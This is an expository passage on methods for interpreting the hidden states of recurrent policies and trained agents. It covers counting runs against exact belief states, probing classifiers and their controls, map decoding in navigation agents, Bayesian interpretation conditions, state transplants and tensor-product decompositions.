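Information, the first of Harding's criteria, is the easiest to measure because most recurrent policies run in simulators, where an interpreter can look up everything the policy cannot see. She runs the policy many times and records the hidden state h and the true environment state x at each step. From these pairs she estimates p(x | h), the probability of each environment state given the hidden state. If the environment is simple enough, she also computes the exact belief state from the observations and compares it with her estimate.

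### Counting runs in the corridor

In 10,000 runs of the corridor policy, the expected counts are as follows.

| Final value of h | Runs with goal on the left | Runs with goal on the right | Share on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 2,560 | 40 | 64/65 (0.985) |
| +1 | 1,920 | 480 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 480 | 1,920 | 0.2 |
| −3 | 40 | 2,560 | 1/65 (0.015) |

The last column equals the exact belief state. Since each increase of 1 in h quadruples the odds on "left" (0.8/0.2 = 4), the odds after any sequence of signals are 4^h, and

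p(left | h) = 4^h / (1 + 4^h)

The formula does not depend on the number of signals received so far. A value of +1 indicates "left" with probability 0.8 after the first signal and after the third, so the interpreter can pool data from all the steps. If a policy's code changed from step to step, she would need a separate estimate for each.

A unit that kept only the latest signal, so that h(t) = o(t), would not match the belief state. When it ends at +1, the goal is on the left in 80 per cent of runs, so p(left | h) is again 0.8. But the exact belief after three signals, the last of them +1, may be 64/65, 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the first two. The estimate of 0.8 is the average of these, weighted by how often each occurs. An estimate of p(x | h) is always correct on average for the runs it came from, so only a comparison with the belief state shows that the unit has lost evidence.

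The estimate also depends on which runs the interpreter records. If she collects runs in which the goal is on the left nine times out of ten, a final value of +1 indicates "left" with probability 36/37, even though the network hasn't changed. She therefore has to say which distribution of environments she used. On a theory that ties content to training history, the natural choice is the distribution the policy was trained on.

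### Content in degrees

A stricter reading uses no probabilities and takes the content of h to be the set of worlds in which h can occur, which is a proposition in possible-worlds semantics. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) mentions a similar, older approach, the "situated automata" of Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, whose states track logical propositions about the world.

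In the corridor, the strict reading assigns every value of h the same set, {left, right}, because every value is compatible with both goals. Even +3 occurs in 40 runs with the goal on the right. The set therefore carries no information about the goal. Dretske's requirement of probability 1 failed here for the same reason. The strict reading works if the signals never err. With noisy signals, content has to come in degrees, because otherwise the interpreter would have to round 64/65 up to certainty, and nothing in the policy determines where to start rounding.

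Brian Skyrms proposed a measure of this kind in *Signals* (2010), a book on how simple signalling systems acquire meaning. He compares the probability of each state of the world after the signal with its probability before:

content of h about x = log2 [ p(x | h) / p(x) ]

The information in a hidden state is measured in bits. A final value of +1 raises the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives log2(1.6) = 0.68 bits, and +3 gives 0.98 bits. For "right", the figures are −1.32 and −5.02. Skyrms defines the content of a signal as the whole list of these numbers, one for each state of the world. The whole list is needed here because the figures for "left" alone make +1 and +3 look similar. A probability that starts at 1/2 can gain at most one bit, but there is no limit to how many bits it can lose.

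Averaging over all runs gives the mutual information between h and the goal, 0.594 bits out of a possible 1. For the unit that keeps only the latest signal, the mutual information is 0.278 bits.

Such numbers describe how probabilities shift, and they don't give a hidden state any content that could be false. If h ends at +1 and the goal is on the right, the run is one of the 480 runs that made the figure 0.8. Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao similarly argue in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2018) that people who discuss these systems tacitly rely on something richer than information, especially when false content matters. They define a "functional content" that depends on which states of the world keep the use of a signal stable. Bits can therefore satisfy Harding's first criterion but not her third.

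### Probes and their controls

Counting works for a unit with four final values, but a hidden state of 64 real numbers may never occur twice, so the interpreter has to generalise from similar states. The usual way is to train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a procedure in which the original network stays fixed while a second model learns to predict a property from the network's activations. The second model's accuracy on fresh data serves as evidence that the activations contain information about the property. Researchers used probes heavily between 2016 and 2019, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that this produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but that what one can conclude from the presence of that information still needs careful thought.

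A probe's accuracy means little without an upper and a lower bound. In the corridor, no probe of the final state can identify the goal's side in more than 89.6 per cent of runs, because the signals don't contain enough information to do better. A score of 89.6 per cent is therefore not a sign that the network represents the goal imperfectly. A probe given only the latest signal scores 80 per cent, which provides a lower bound. Belinkov also reports that randomised versions of a network often retain much of the information that a probe can read, which makes them a useful baseline.

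A high score may also reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's. For the corridor policy that stores the three signals in three separate units, a linear probe that gives each unit the same weight predicts the goal's side with 89.6 per cent accuracy, the same as a probe of the one-unit policy. But here the probe adds the signals, so the interpreter cannot tell from the score alone whether the network has combined them or only stored them.

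A probe can also memorise its training examples. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, which Belinkov summarises. They gave the probe random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracted its accuracy on these from its accuracy on the real property. The difference, which they called selectivity, tended to be high for linear probes and low for non-linear ones, even when the non-linear probes were accurate. The method was designed for properties of single words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. For a maze policy, one could give each maze a random label, or test the probe on mazes it was not trained on. Neither method would detect the probe that adds up three signals, since that probe has not memorised anything.

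Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address the difference between having information and making it accessible. Mutual information ignores this difference. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same mutual information with the document's topic, because the measure allows unlimited work on decryption. They therefore use a measure that restricts the probe to a chosen family V, such as linear models followed by a conversion to probabilities. If H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average surprise about Y that a probe in V can reach from R, in bits, then the information about a property Y that a state φ adds to a baseline B is

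I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ)

To estimate it, the interpreter trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the state together, and subtracts.

The simpler practice of probing the state and the baseline separately, then subtracting, can underestimate what a state adds when it complements the baseline. Suppose a corridor network stores only the sum of the first two signals, because its readout receives the third directly. The stored sum carries 0.461 bits about the goal and the third signal, which is the baseline, carries 0.278, so subtraction gives the state 0.18 bits. Together they carry 0.594 bits, so conditional probing gives the state 0.32. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers above a layer of word vectors. For part-of-speech tags, subtraction gave the first LSTM layer 0.20 bits and the second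 0.16. Conditioning on the word vectors gave 0.22 and 0.20, which reduced the difference between the layers by about half.

Restricting the family of probes can hide information, because networks can use codes that simple probes miss. For example, two units might have the same sign when the evidence favours "left" and opposite signs when it favours "right", with each unit positive half the time in either case. A linear probe trained to predict probabilities can then do no better than answer 1/2 for every state, although a probe that multiplies the two values can recover which side the evidence favours. LSTMs and GRUs multiply activations by gates at every step, so they could easily use a code of this kind. A failed linear probe thus shows only that the information is not linearly accessible. Belinkov describes a proposal to report accuracy for a range of probes of increasing complexity, which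 seems sensible for recurrent policies too.

Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the policy uses the information the probe decodes. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a linguistic property had the same value throughout the original network's training data, so it could not help with the task. Probes sometimes learned to predict the property from the network's activations anyway.

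### Maps in blind navigation agents

Navigation agents are a good test for these methods, because an agent finding its way through a house might store a map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no vision or touch. At each step they received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. They received a reward for progress towards the goal and for reaching it.

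The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in houses they had never visited. When Wijmans and colleagues recomputed the hidden state from only the latest observation, success fell to nearly zero. Performance improved as the state covered more steps, up to about 1,000. Agents trained with a fixed memory of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could manage, also did worse than agents with unlimited memory. This suggests that the original agents' lack of training with a shortened memory does not fully explain the drop.

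The agents had no collision sensor, yet a linear probe of the hidden state predicted whether the last action had caused a collision with 98 per cent accuracy on new data. A second probe, trained to rely on few units, reached 96 per cent using 10 of the state's 3,072 units. Wijmans and colleagues compared these figures with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A stricter baseline would be a probe given the last action and the last two positions, because a forward move that covers too little ground reveals a collision. Comparing the hidden-state probes with this baseline would show how much the network's processing made collisions easier to decode.

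For the maps, they did use a demanding control. They trained a decoder to predict, from the agent's final hidden state, which parts of the house within 2.5 metres of its path were free to walk through. As a baseline, they led an untrained LSTM along the same path and decoded its final state. The limit-cycle experiments of Li and colleagues lacked this comparison with an untrained network. Overlap with the true map averaged 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones, where overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true maps divided by the area covered by either. Training therefore adds information about the layout, although the decoded maps are still fairly inaccurate.

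Part of the decoded map may also come from the decoder. When an agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often predicted a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues note that predictions about places the agent has not visited also rely on regularities in how houses are built. The decoder could have learned these regularities itself, so the interpreter cannot assume that the second wall came from the hidden state.

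They also transplanted the final hidden state of an agent that had reached the goal into a second agent of the same design, which then began the same journey. The second agent had trained with such transplants in other houses. Its path efficiency, a score that is 100 when every attempt succeeds by the shortest route, was 85.0, against 62.9 for the first agent. It beat controls that started with an empty state, or with the state of an untrained network, by only 13 points, so the transplanted state accounts for only part of the gain. The state helped equally on the way back from the goal to the start, which would not obviously happen if it held only a list of moves. But since the second agent learned to read the transplanted state, it is a kind of probe, and the result is better evidence of what the state contains than of how the first agent used it.

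The hidden state stored information selectively. Decoders of the agent's earlier positions did worse on detours that looped back than on the rest of the route. The stored information also depended on what the agent could sense. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map decoding on agents with a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of maps. They suspect that the camera made simpler solutions possible. If so, success at navigation is not by itself a reason to expect a map in the hidden state, and each new policy has to be tested separately.

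### Belief states in trained agents

The most direct test of the belief-state reading compares hidden states with exactly computed beliefs. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) ran this test on five types of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. The networks learned by recurrent Q-learning to estimate the total future reward for each action, with later rewards counting for less, and the policy picked the action with the highest estimate. During training, the researchers repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief state, using a separate neural network that finds a lower bound on it and can detect non-linear relations.

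Information about a belief differs from information about the world. In the corridor, the final value of h completely determines the belief, and its four values occur almost equally often. h therefore carries almost exactly 2 bits about the belief state but only 0.594 bits about the goal.

One of the test environments, the T-maze, resembles the corridor. The agent walks down a passage of length L and must turn up or down at the end, where a treasure lies on one side. The first observation reveals the side, and the agent has to remember it. With L = 50 there are 102 possible situations before the end, and an optimal policy visits them equally often. A hidden state can therefore carry at most log2(102) = 6.67 bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 earned the maximum reward. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between information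 and reward was 0.82. It was between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other environments, which included a T-maze with L = 100, a T-maze in which the agent sometimes moved in a random direction, and a mountain where the agent had only a noisy reading of its altitude.

In the T-maze without random moves, the agent's observations and actions determine its true situation, so the belief state is always certain. The strict reading would work in this environment, and the experiment shows that the network keeps track of its situation, not that it weighs probabilities. The number of bits is also higher than the optimal policy needs, since that policy only has to remember which way to turn, which takes one bit, and notice when it has arrived. The extra bits probably come from the training method, because a network has to know how far away the treasure is to estimate discounted rewards. Lambrechts and colleagues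 note more generally that estimating these values usually requires a richer summary of the past than acting optimally does.

The measure can also be high when a network has only stored its observations. The three-unit corridor policy computes no odds, but its stored signals determine the belief state and so carry almost 2 bits about it. A network that remembered its whole history would always reach the maximum. Lambrechts and colleagues partly ruled out this explanation for a trained GRU by adding variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and giving the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the information in the hidden state about the relevant variables rose and the information about the irrelevant ones fell, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. A network that stored everything would not show this pattern. (The result does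 not favour the belief-state reading over the value-gradient reading of Leeftink and colleagues, since irrelevant variables should drop out on either.) The number of bits is still a poor guide to what matters to a policy. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the hidden state still carried more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about them.

Mikulik and colleagues looked for more than shared information in meta-trained agents, which face a new task in each episode and have to learn it within the episode using only their hidden state. They used ten prediction tasks, such as estimating the bias of a coin, and four tasks in which the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. For every task, they could compute the best possible Bayesian agent, which needs to keep only a few running statistics, such as the counts of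 heads and tails for a coin.

Mikulik and colleagues used the computer science concept of simulation to compare how the two agents work internally. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ translates each state of N into a state of M, so that for every sequence of inputs the translated states follow M's rules and produce the same outputs as N. Trained networks meet this definition only approximately, so the researchers trained a small network to serve as φ and measured the errors in the translated states and in the outputs computed from them.

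Translating LSTM states into Bayesian states left both errors almost negligible. Translating in the opposite direction sometimes gave wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs distinguish histories that the Bayesian agent treats alike, such as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. The corridor policies show how such distinctions would cause errors. Every state of the three-unit policy translates into a value of h, but h = +1 corresponds to three different states of that policy, and no function of h can pick the right one. This failure doesn't matter to an interpreter, who only needs to get from hidden states to beliefs.

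More worryingly, untrained LSTMs often had low errors in the translated states too, especially in the slot-machine tasks. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that this happens because a large random network gives almost every history its own state, so a flexible φ can compute the statistics itself. This is the problem of the probe that does the adding, and it makes a good translation of states weak evidence unless the outputs also match. The trained agents did well on both tests.

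Whether meta-training produces Bayes-optimal agents depends on the objective. Mikulik and colleagues trained their agents to maximise expected reward or minimise prediction error. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modified meta-training to produce agents that respond to risk and behave differently when they lack knowledge. A Bayes-optimal agent does neither, since it maximises only expected return and treats unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. An interpreter who knows only that an agent was meta-trained therefore can't assume that its hidden state is a Bayesian summary for maximising expected reward.

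### When an internal state may count as a Bayesian belief

All of these experiments compare hidden states with beliefs that the researchers computed from a known environment. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start from the machine instead and ask when anyone may consistently treat its states as beliefs. An interpretation in their sense has two parts. One is a map B that assigns to each state h a probability B(g | h) for every hypothesis g. The other is a model M that gives the probability M(o | g) of each observation if g is true. For hypotheses that do not change over time, the interpretation is consistent if, whenever observation o can take the machine from state h to state h′,

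B(g | h) × M(o | g) = P(o | h) × B(g | h′)

where P(o | h) is the sum of B(g | h) × M(o | g) over all hypotheses. This is Bayes' rule, with the old state supplying the prior and the new state the posterior.

The corridor unit satisfies the condition. For example, let h = +1 and the next signal be +1. For the hypothesis "left", the left side of the equation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On the right side, the probability of the signal is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the belief at h = +2 is 16/17. Their product is also 0.64.

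The unit that keeps only the latest signal does not satisfy this condition under the same interpretation. At +1 its belief would be 0.8, and a second +1 should raise this to 16/17, but the unit's state does not change. Virgo and colleagues also give a more general condition for hypotheses that change over time. Under that condition, the unit can be interpreted as reasoning perfectly about a different world, in which the goal jumps to a random side before each signal. Old signals are useless in that world, so 0.8 is the correct belief.

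Consistency alone therefore does not determine which interpretation is correct. Virgo and colleagues give an example of a counter identical to the corridor unit, but they interpret it using signals that are correct with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8. On that reading, +1 means "left" with probability 0.75. (Their printed formula for the beliefs swaps the two hypotheses and includes a stray factor of 1/2.) Any other reliability or prior would be equally consistent, as would treating +1 signals as evidence for "right". Virgo and colleagues accept this and conclude that a system's dynamics cannot determine the correct interpretation. They leave open the possibility that wider facts might do so, such as a designer's intention or a history of selection. For a policy, training history would be one such fact.

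The condition also places no constraint on what happens after an observation to which the interpretation assigns zero probability. The forgetful unit could thus count as a reasoner that takes every signal to be infallible and changes its belief whenever a signal contradicts the previous one. In other cases the condition is very strict. If a finite machine can move from any state to any other under every input, the only consistent interpretations give all its states the same belief. Noise in the hidden state can therefore rule out an exact Bayesian reading even if the policy behaves almost perfectly. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, which trained networks would need.

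Their 2021 condition also leaves out actions. This omission matters for most policies, whose actions affect what they observe, though not in the corridor. *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the approach by also requiring the system's actions to be optimal given the beliefs and goals that the interpretation assigns.

Because the condition does not mention the real environment, it allows beliefs that are consistent but wrong. Suppose someone moves the corridor policy, trained with signals that were 80 per cent reliable, into a corridor where they are 60 per cent reliable. In new runs, the goal is on the left in 77 per cent of the cases where the state is +3. An interpretation based on these runs assigns +3 a 77 per cent belief that the goal is on the left, while one based on training still assigns it 98.5 per cent, and both satisfy the condition. The state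 is overconfident in the new corridor if its training history fixes its content, but it can't be overconfident if its content is whatever it currently indicates.

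## Finding truth conditions by putting the same state into different worlds

When an interpreter records ordinary runs, each hidden state comes with the observations that produced it. She can also take a state out of its run, put it into a world where it would not have arisen, and record what the network does there. Repeating this for many worlds gives a table of what the network does in each, and if the network is suitable, the table comes close to a statement of the state's truth conditions.

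### One message in many scenes

*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) applies this method to a communication game. The speaker sees a scene of 1 to 20 objects and knows which are the targets. The listener sees the same scene and has to find the targets from the speaker's message. The GENX dataset contains 4,170 descriptions from people who had already played this game, covering 273 scenes. Each description comes with a logical formula that a computer can evaluate in any other scene.

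Andreas and Klein replaced both players with networks. The speaker is a GRU that encodes the scene and the targets as a vector of 64 numbers. The listener is a feedforward network that takes this vector and the features of one object and predicts whether the object is a target. They trained the pair on randomly generated scenes, without any language, until the listener's predictions were almost all correct. Training supplied the right answer for every object, and the networks took no actions and earned no reward, so together they were a supervised encoder-decoder rather than a policy.

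Suppose a scene contains a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, and the red square is the target. "The red one" and "the square" both pick it out, and the speaker network's vector also leads the listener to it. This doesn't show that the vector means the same as either phrase, since messages with different meanings can pick out the same object, just as "cordate" and "renate" apply to the same actual animals. In a scene with a red circle and a blue square, "the red one" would pick out the circle and "the square" would pick out the square, so the vector would differ from at least one of the phrases in what it picks out.

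Andreas and Klein held each vector fixed, gave the listener other scenes from the dataset, and tabulated its verdict on every object. They made matching tables for the human formulas by evaluating them in the same scenes, then compared the two sets. Logically equivalent messages always have identical tables, but messages with identical tables are only probably equivalent, because the sample of scenes is finite. For each scene, a table gives a set of objects rather than a single truth value, so a vector works like a predicate such as "is red". It has truth conditions if it is read as a sentence such as "the targets are exactly the red things".

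They tried to predict the listener's verdicts in three ways. The random prediction is a guess. The literal prediction assumes that the message is a list of the original targets and that the listener accepts only objects that exactly match one of them. The human prediction uses the most common human description of the original targets.

| Prediction | Single objects | Whole scenes | Whole tables |
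|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Literal | 74% | 27% | 5% |
| Human | 92% | 63% | 35% |

A vector and a human description have the same truth conditions only if their whole tables agree, so the most important figure is the 35 per cent of vectors for which they did. The other vectors still have tables, and therefore truth conditions over the sampled scenes, but the most common human description does not translate them exactly. A less common description might have fitted some of them better. The method also tests the listener outside its training conditions, since in training it only received messages made for the scene in front of it. Its verdicts in other scenes could have been arbitrary, but then the human descriptions would not have predicted 92 per cent of them.

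### Negation, disjunction and conjunction

The tables also made it possible to look for structure among the vectors. Andreas and Klein collected pairs of vectors f and f′ whose tables exactly matched a formula and its negation, such as "red" and "not red". They then found the matrix N that minimises

Σ ‖N f − f′‖²

where the sum runs over all the pairs. If the network had placed its messages at random points, no single matrix could turn each one into its negation. They applied N to new vectors and compared the listener's verdicts with the negated formulas. For disjunction ("or") and conjunction ("and") they fitted a matrix M in each case, so that Mf + Mf′ approximated the vector for the combined formula. The table gives the agreement with the logical prediction, with the literal prediction's score in brackets.

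| Operation | Single objects | Whole scenes | Whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 97% (50%) | 81% (12%) | 45% (3%) |
| Disjunction | 92% (58%) | 54% (9%) | 19% (1%) |
| Conjunction | 90% (81%) | 56% (19%) | 37% (1%) |

Negation works best, and plots of the vectors show that N acts roughly like a reflection through a central point. The 90 per cent for conjunction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the literal prediction already reaches 81 per cent. That baseline is probably high because few objects satisfy a conjunction, so any two sets of predictions that are mostly "no" will mostly agree. The results for whole tables are better evidence, at 37 per cent against 1 per cent.

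These results cover only vectors whose tables matched a known formula, and messages with no human equivalent may behave differently. The researchers applied N and M themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the speaker network forms its message for "not red" by transforming its message for "red". Andreas and Klein leave open what happens when several operations are nested.

### Memory as a message to the later policy

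Andreas and Klein point out that one can view any encoder-decoder as a communication protocol. A recurrent policy can be divided the same way at any step t. The policy up to t is the speaker, h(t) is the message, and the policy after t is the listener, which observes the world from then on but has no other access to the past. To find the truth conditions of h(t), an interpreter holds h(t) fixed, varies the world, and tabulates the policy's actions.

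*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) studies agents that save notes in files before the system clears their working context. Erasing the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and replacing them with notes from another task lowered it by 11.5 points. But such notes can use words that had conventional meanings before the agent existed.

A hidden state has no conventional meaning, and no convention holds between the policy at earlier and later steps. The weights are the same at both, so the policy could not change its code at one step and keep the old code at the other. Training can still fit the state to the way later steps use it, because errors at those steps normally help to adjust the weights that produced it.

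Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, measured how much this fit matters. Their policy, a transformer with a recurrent memory, has direct access to at most its 32 most recent steps. It keeps a summary of everything older in four vectors, which it rewrites every 32 steps. In one task, the policy observed cards from four categories and had to report how many from a given category had appeared. It answered 98.9 per cent of the queries correctly. When they trained it without letting later errors adjust how it wrote the summary, accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent. A policy without the summary reached 68.0 per cent.

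About three quarters of the benefit thus remained even though training no longer adapted the writing to the reader. The reader can therefore learn to use a summary that was not made for it. The table method works whether or not the summary was adapted to the reader, because it relies only on what the reader does with the state.

A hidden state differs from a message in two other ways. The listener in the reference game gives its verdicts once, whereas a policy rewrites the memory it reads as it goes, so the interpreter has to observe its choice before new observations replace the old content. An agent can also keep information outside its hidden state. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) considers agents that can store information in their environment instead of in their internal memory, and finds that recordings of ordinary behaviour don't reveal which they use. If an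 agent uses its environment, an interpreter who moves only its hidden state won't move the information it stored.

### The red arm and the left arm

A variant of the corridor example shows what a transplant can settle. One arm at the end of the corridor is red and the other is blue, and the two can be swapped. Let s be +1 if the red arm is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The agent can see s throughout. The goal is equally likely to be in either arm, whatever the layout, and the three signals now indicate its colour, with +1 for red and −1 for blue. Each signal is still correct with probability 0.8. Consider two policies:

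- The colour policy adds up the signals, h(t) = h(t−1) + o(t), and turns left if s × h(3) is positive.
- The side policy converts each signal before adding it, h(t) = h(t−1) + s × o(t), and turns left if h(3) is positive.

Otherwise they turn right. Since s is constant during a run, both policies always make the same turn, and both reach the goal in 89.6 per cent of runs. If the red arm is on the left, even their hidden states are identical at every step. An interpreter who has recorded only this layout will find that a final value of +1 precedes a left turn into the red arm in both policies, so she can't tell whether the state concerns the red arm or the left arm.

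She now takes the value +1 from one of these runs and transplants it into both layouts just before the turn. If the red arm is on the left, both policies turn left as before. If it is on the right, the colour policy turns right and the side policy turns left.

To get from these choices to truth conditions, she also has to vary the goal's position. The policies can't see the goal, so moving it changes only whether the turn succeeds. Under Millikan's theory, a state would be true in the worlds where the turn it produces reaches the goal.

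| Red arm | Goal | Colour policy with h = +1 | Side policy with h = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | red arm, left | turns left: true | turns left: true |
| left | blue arm, right | turns left: false | turns left: false |
| right | red arm, right | turns right: true | turns left: false |
| right | blue arm, left | turns right: false | turns left: true |

The colour policy's state is true in exactly the worlds where the goal is in the red arm, and the side policy's state is true in exactly those where the goal is on the left. These sets of worlds are different propositions, although the state is the number +1 in both policies. As long as the red arm stays on the left, the two states are either both true or both false, so success in the original world could not show which interpretation was correct.

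Counting runs in both layouts would also have separated these policies, because across both layouts, +1 in the colour policy doesn't indicate the goal's side. But counting works here only because one unit can't hold both facts. *ALER* (2026) tested an agent in a T-maze where a flag can invert the rule that links the initial cue to the correct turn. Probes recovered the cue, the flag and the required turn from the same internal vector with perfect accuracy. The interpreter has to change the world or the state to find out which of these the later steps rely on.

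The values +1 and +3 have the same entries in the table above because they lead to the same turns in all four worlds. They can lead to different turns when the worlds also differ in what the agent observes next. If two more signals arrive and both indicate blue, a value of +1 falls to −1 and the colour policy turns into the blue arm, whereas a value of +3 falls to +1 and the policy still turns into the red arm. A table that includes later evidence can therefore show how strongly a state favours its content, as well as what that content is.

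### Transplants in a trained policy

Wang and colleagues carried out transplants on a policy trained to play Dark Key-to-Door, a game in which the agent searches a room of 8 × 8 cells for a hidden key and then for a hidden door. The agent sees its own position and plays the same room many times, so it does better if it remembers where the key was. About halfway through a task, the researchers replaced its summary with one from a different task, the donor, and changed nothing else. On the next attempt, the agent visited the donor's key cell far more often than it did with its own summary or a blank one. With this false memory, it also opened fewer doors over the rest of the task than an agent given a blank summary.

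This is close to the experiment proposed earlier for the maze agents whose states settle into loops. The starting cell is part of each task's hidden layout, so a stored list of moves would usually have led the agent somewhere other than the donor's key. The result therefore suggests that the summary represents a place rather than a list of moves. It doesn't show how the summary picks out that place. The agent observes its coordinates and the room has no other landmarks, so the researchers had nothing like the coloured arms to swap.

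Here the policy itself uses the transplanted state, with its weights frozen, whereas the second navigation agent of Wijmans and colleagues had trained with transplants. In the card task, too, the policy answered with the counts that the donor's summary implied, until the next rewrite moved its answers partly back towards the true counts.

For coding agents, mismatched notes did slightly less harm on average than blank ones. The agents may have detected that the notes concerned another task, or some of the advice may have been general enough to help anyway. The Key-to-Door policy apparently could not detect that its summary did not fit its situation.

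Even a blank state can have a meaning. When Wang and colleagues reset the summary at every rewrite in the card task, the policy did much worse than one trained without a summary. In training, the blank summary had occurred only at the start of a task, so the policy may have treated it as meaning that no cards had appeared yet, which was false. An interpreter who uses a blank state as a control should build a table for it too.

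To find a state's truth conditions by moving it into a changed world, an interpreter has to record the agent's choices there. *HRM-Agent* (2025) let a recurrent agent keep its state when its maze changed, and measured how fast the state settled. In random mazes, a kept state settled faster than a fresh one, whether or not the maze had changed. The paper takes this as evidence that the state contains a planned path. But a state could settle faster for other reasons, and only the agent's moves in the changed maze would show which path, if any, the state had kept.

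### Parts of a recurrent state

A table gives the truth conditions of a whole state, whereas Davidson's reply about snow and grass needs parts that recur in many states. The main method for finding such parts in recurrent networks uses tensor products, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way to store symbolic structures in vectors. Each element of a structure, the filler, has a vector f, and each position it can occupy, the role, has a vector r. The outer product f ⊗ r, which contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r, stands for that filler in that role. The hypothesis is that a network's state is approximately

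h ≈ W (Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where the sum runs over all the filler-role pairs, and W and b only reshape and shift the result.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested this on GRUs that read up to six digits and then reproduced them. They fitted filler and role vectors to the GRU's states, gave the resulting approximations of those states to the GRU's own decoder, and counted how often it still produced the right digits. The decoder succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time when a digit's role was its position counted from both ends. It succeeded 87 per cent of the time when position was counted only from the left, 11 per cent when only from the right, and never when all the digits shared one role.

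The roles depended on the task. For GRUs that reversed the digits, counting from the right gave 99 per cent and counting from the left only 6. For GRUs that sorted the digits, where the original order didn't matter, a single shared role gave 89 per cent. When the researchers combined different types of encoder and decoder, the decoder largely determined which roles the network learned, which fits the view of memory as a message whose form depends on what reads it.

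Those researchers had to guess the roles in advance, but Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, trained a second network to find them. They studied a GRU that translated commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. With the learned roles, the decoder produced the right sequence in 94.8 per cent of cases, compared with at most 44 per cent with roles designed by hand. The GRU comes closer to a policy, but it still learned from correct answers, and its actions had no effect on what it observed.

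More recently, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether parts of a state can be replaced individually. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, they subtracted the vector for one filler-role pair, such as Z in third place, and added the vector for another, such as U in third place. GRUs that copied, reversed or interleaved letters nearly always produced the output for the edited list. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, 31 kinds of edit worked 90.3 per cent of the time on average. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the tensor product hypothesis for language models in general and derives a range of interpretability methods from it.

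They also left some pairs out when fitting the decomposition, for instance every list with C in third place, and then used it to predict the states for such lists. If a network stored each pair as an unrelated item, the decomposition could match n unfamiliar letters to n places only by chance, which would succeed once in n! attempts. It did much better than this for the GRUs. Davidson required a theory of meaning to generalise in this way. When a theory does, an interpreter who assigns the wrong content to one part will make errors about many states, and can discover her mistake.

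McCoy, Soulos and colleagues caution that even a decomposition that fits well describes only the finished state, not the process that computes it. It may also include structure that the state lacks, since roles that count from both ends will fit a network that counts only from the left. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) found that GRUs with 48 or 64 units distinguished the positions in a sequence by the magnitude of the stored vectors rather than their direction. Larger GRUs gave each position its own linear subspace. If a network only scales each token's vector by a number that depends on its position, the result is still a tensor product, with single numbers as roles, but an interpreter who looks for a separate direction for each position won't find one.

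The fillers in these experiments are digits, letters and words from the network's input, so the decompositions show how a state records what the network received. For a policy, useful roles would be ones such as "colour of the key's arm" and "colour of the door's arm", with "red" and "blue" as fillers. An interpreter could replace the filler for the key's arm, put the edited state into every layout of the arms, and check that only the choices about the key changed.

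## Translating hidden states into words

A table of what a policy does with a hidden state in each world can run to thousands of entries, so someone who has to report what the state means will usually want a phrase instead. Finding that phrase is a translation problem, but translation software learns from texts that exist in two languages, and there are no such texts for English and hidden states. Andreas and colleagues translated the vectors that trained agents send each other without parallel texts, by comparing what a listener would come to believe after receiving a vector with what she would believe after hearing a phrase.

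### Meaning as the belief a message induces

In their games, players a and b each observe part of the situation, x_a and x_b, then act and send each other a message z. A trained agent sends 64 numbers, and a person sends a word or a short phrase. The meaning of a message from a is the belief it gives b about what a observes:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x_a′) p(x_a′, x_b)

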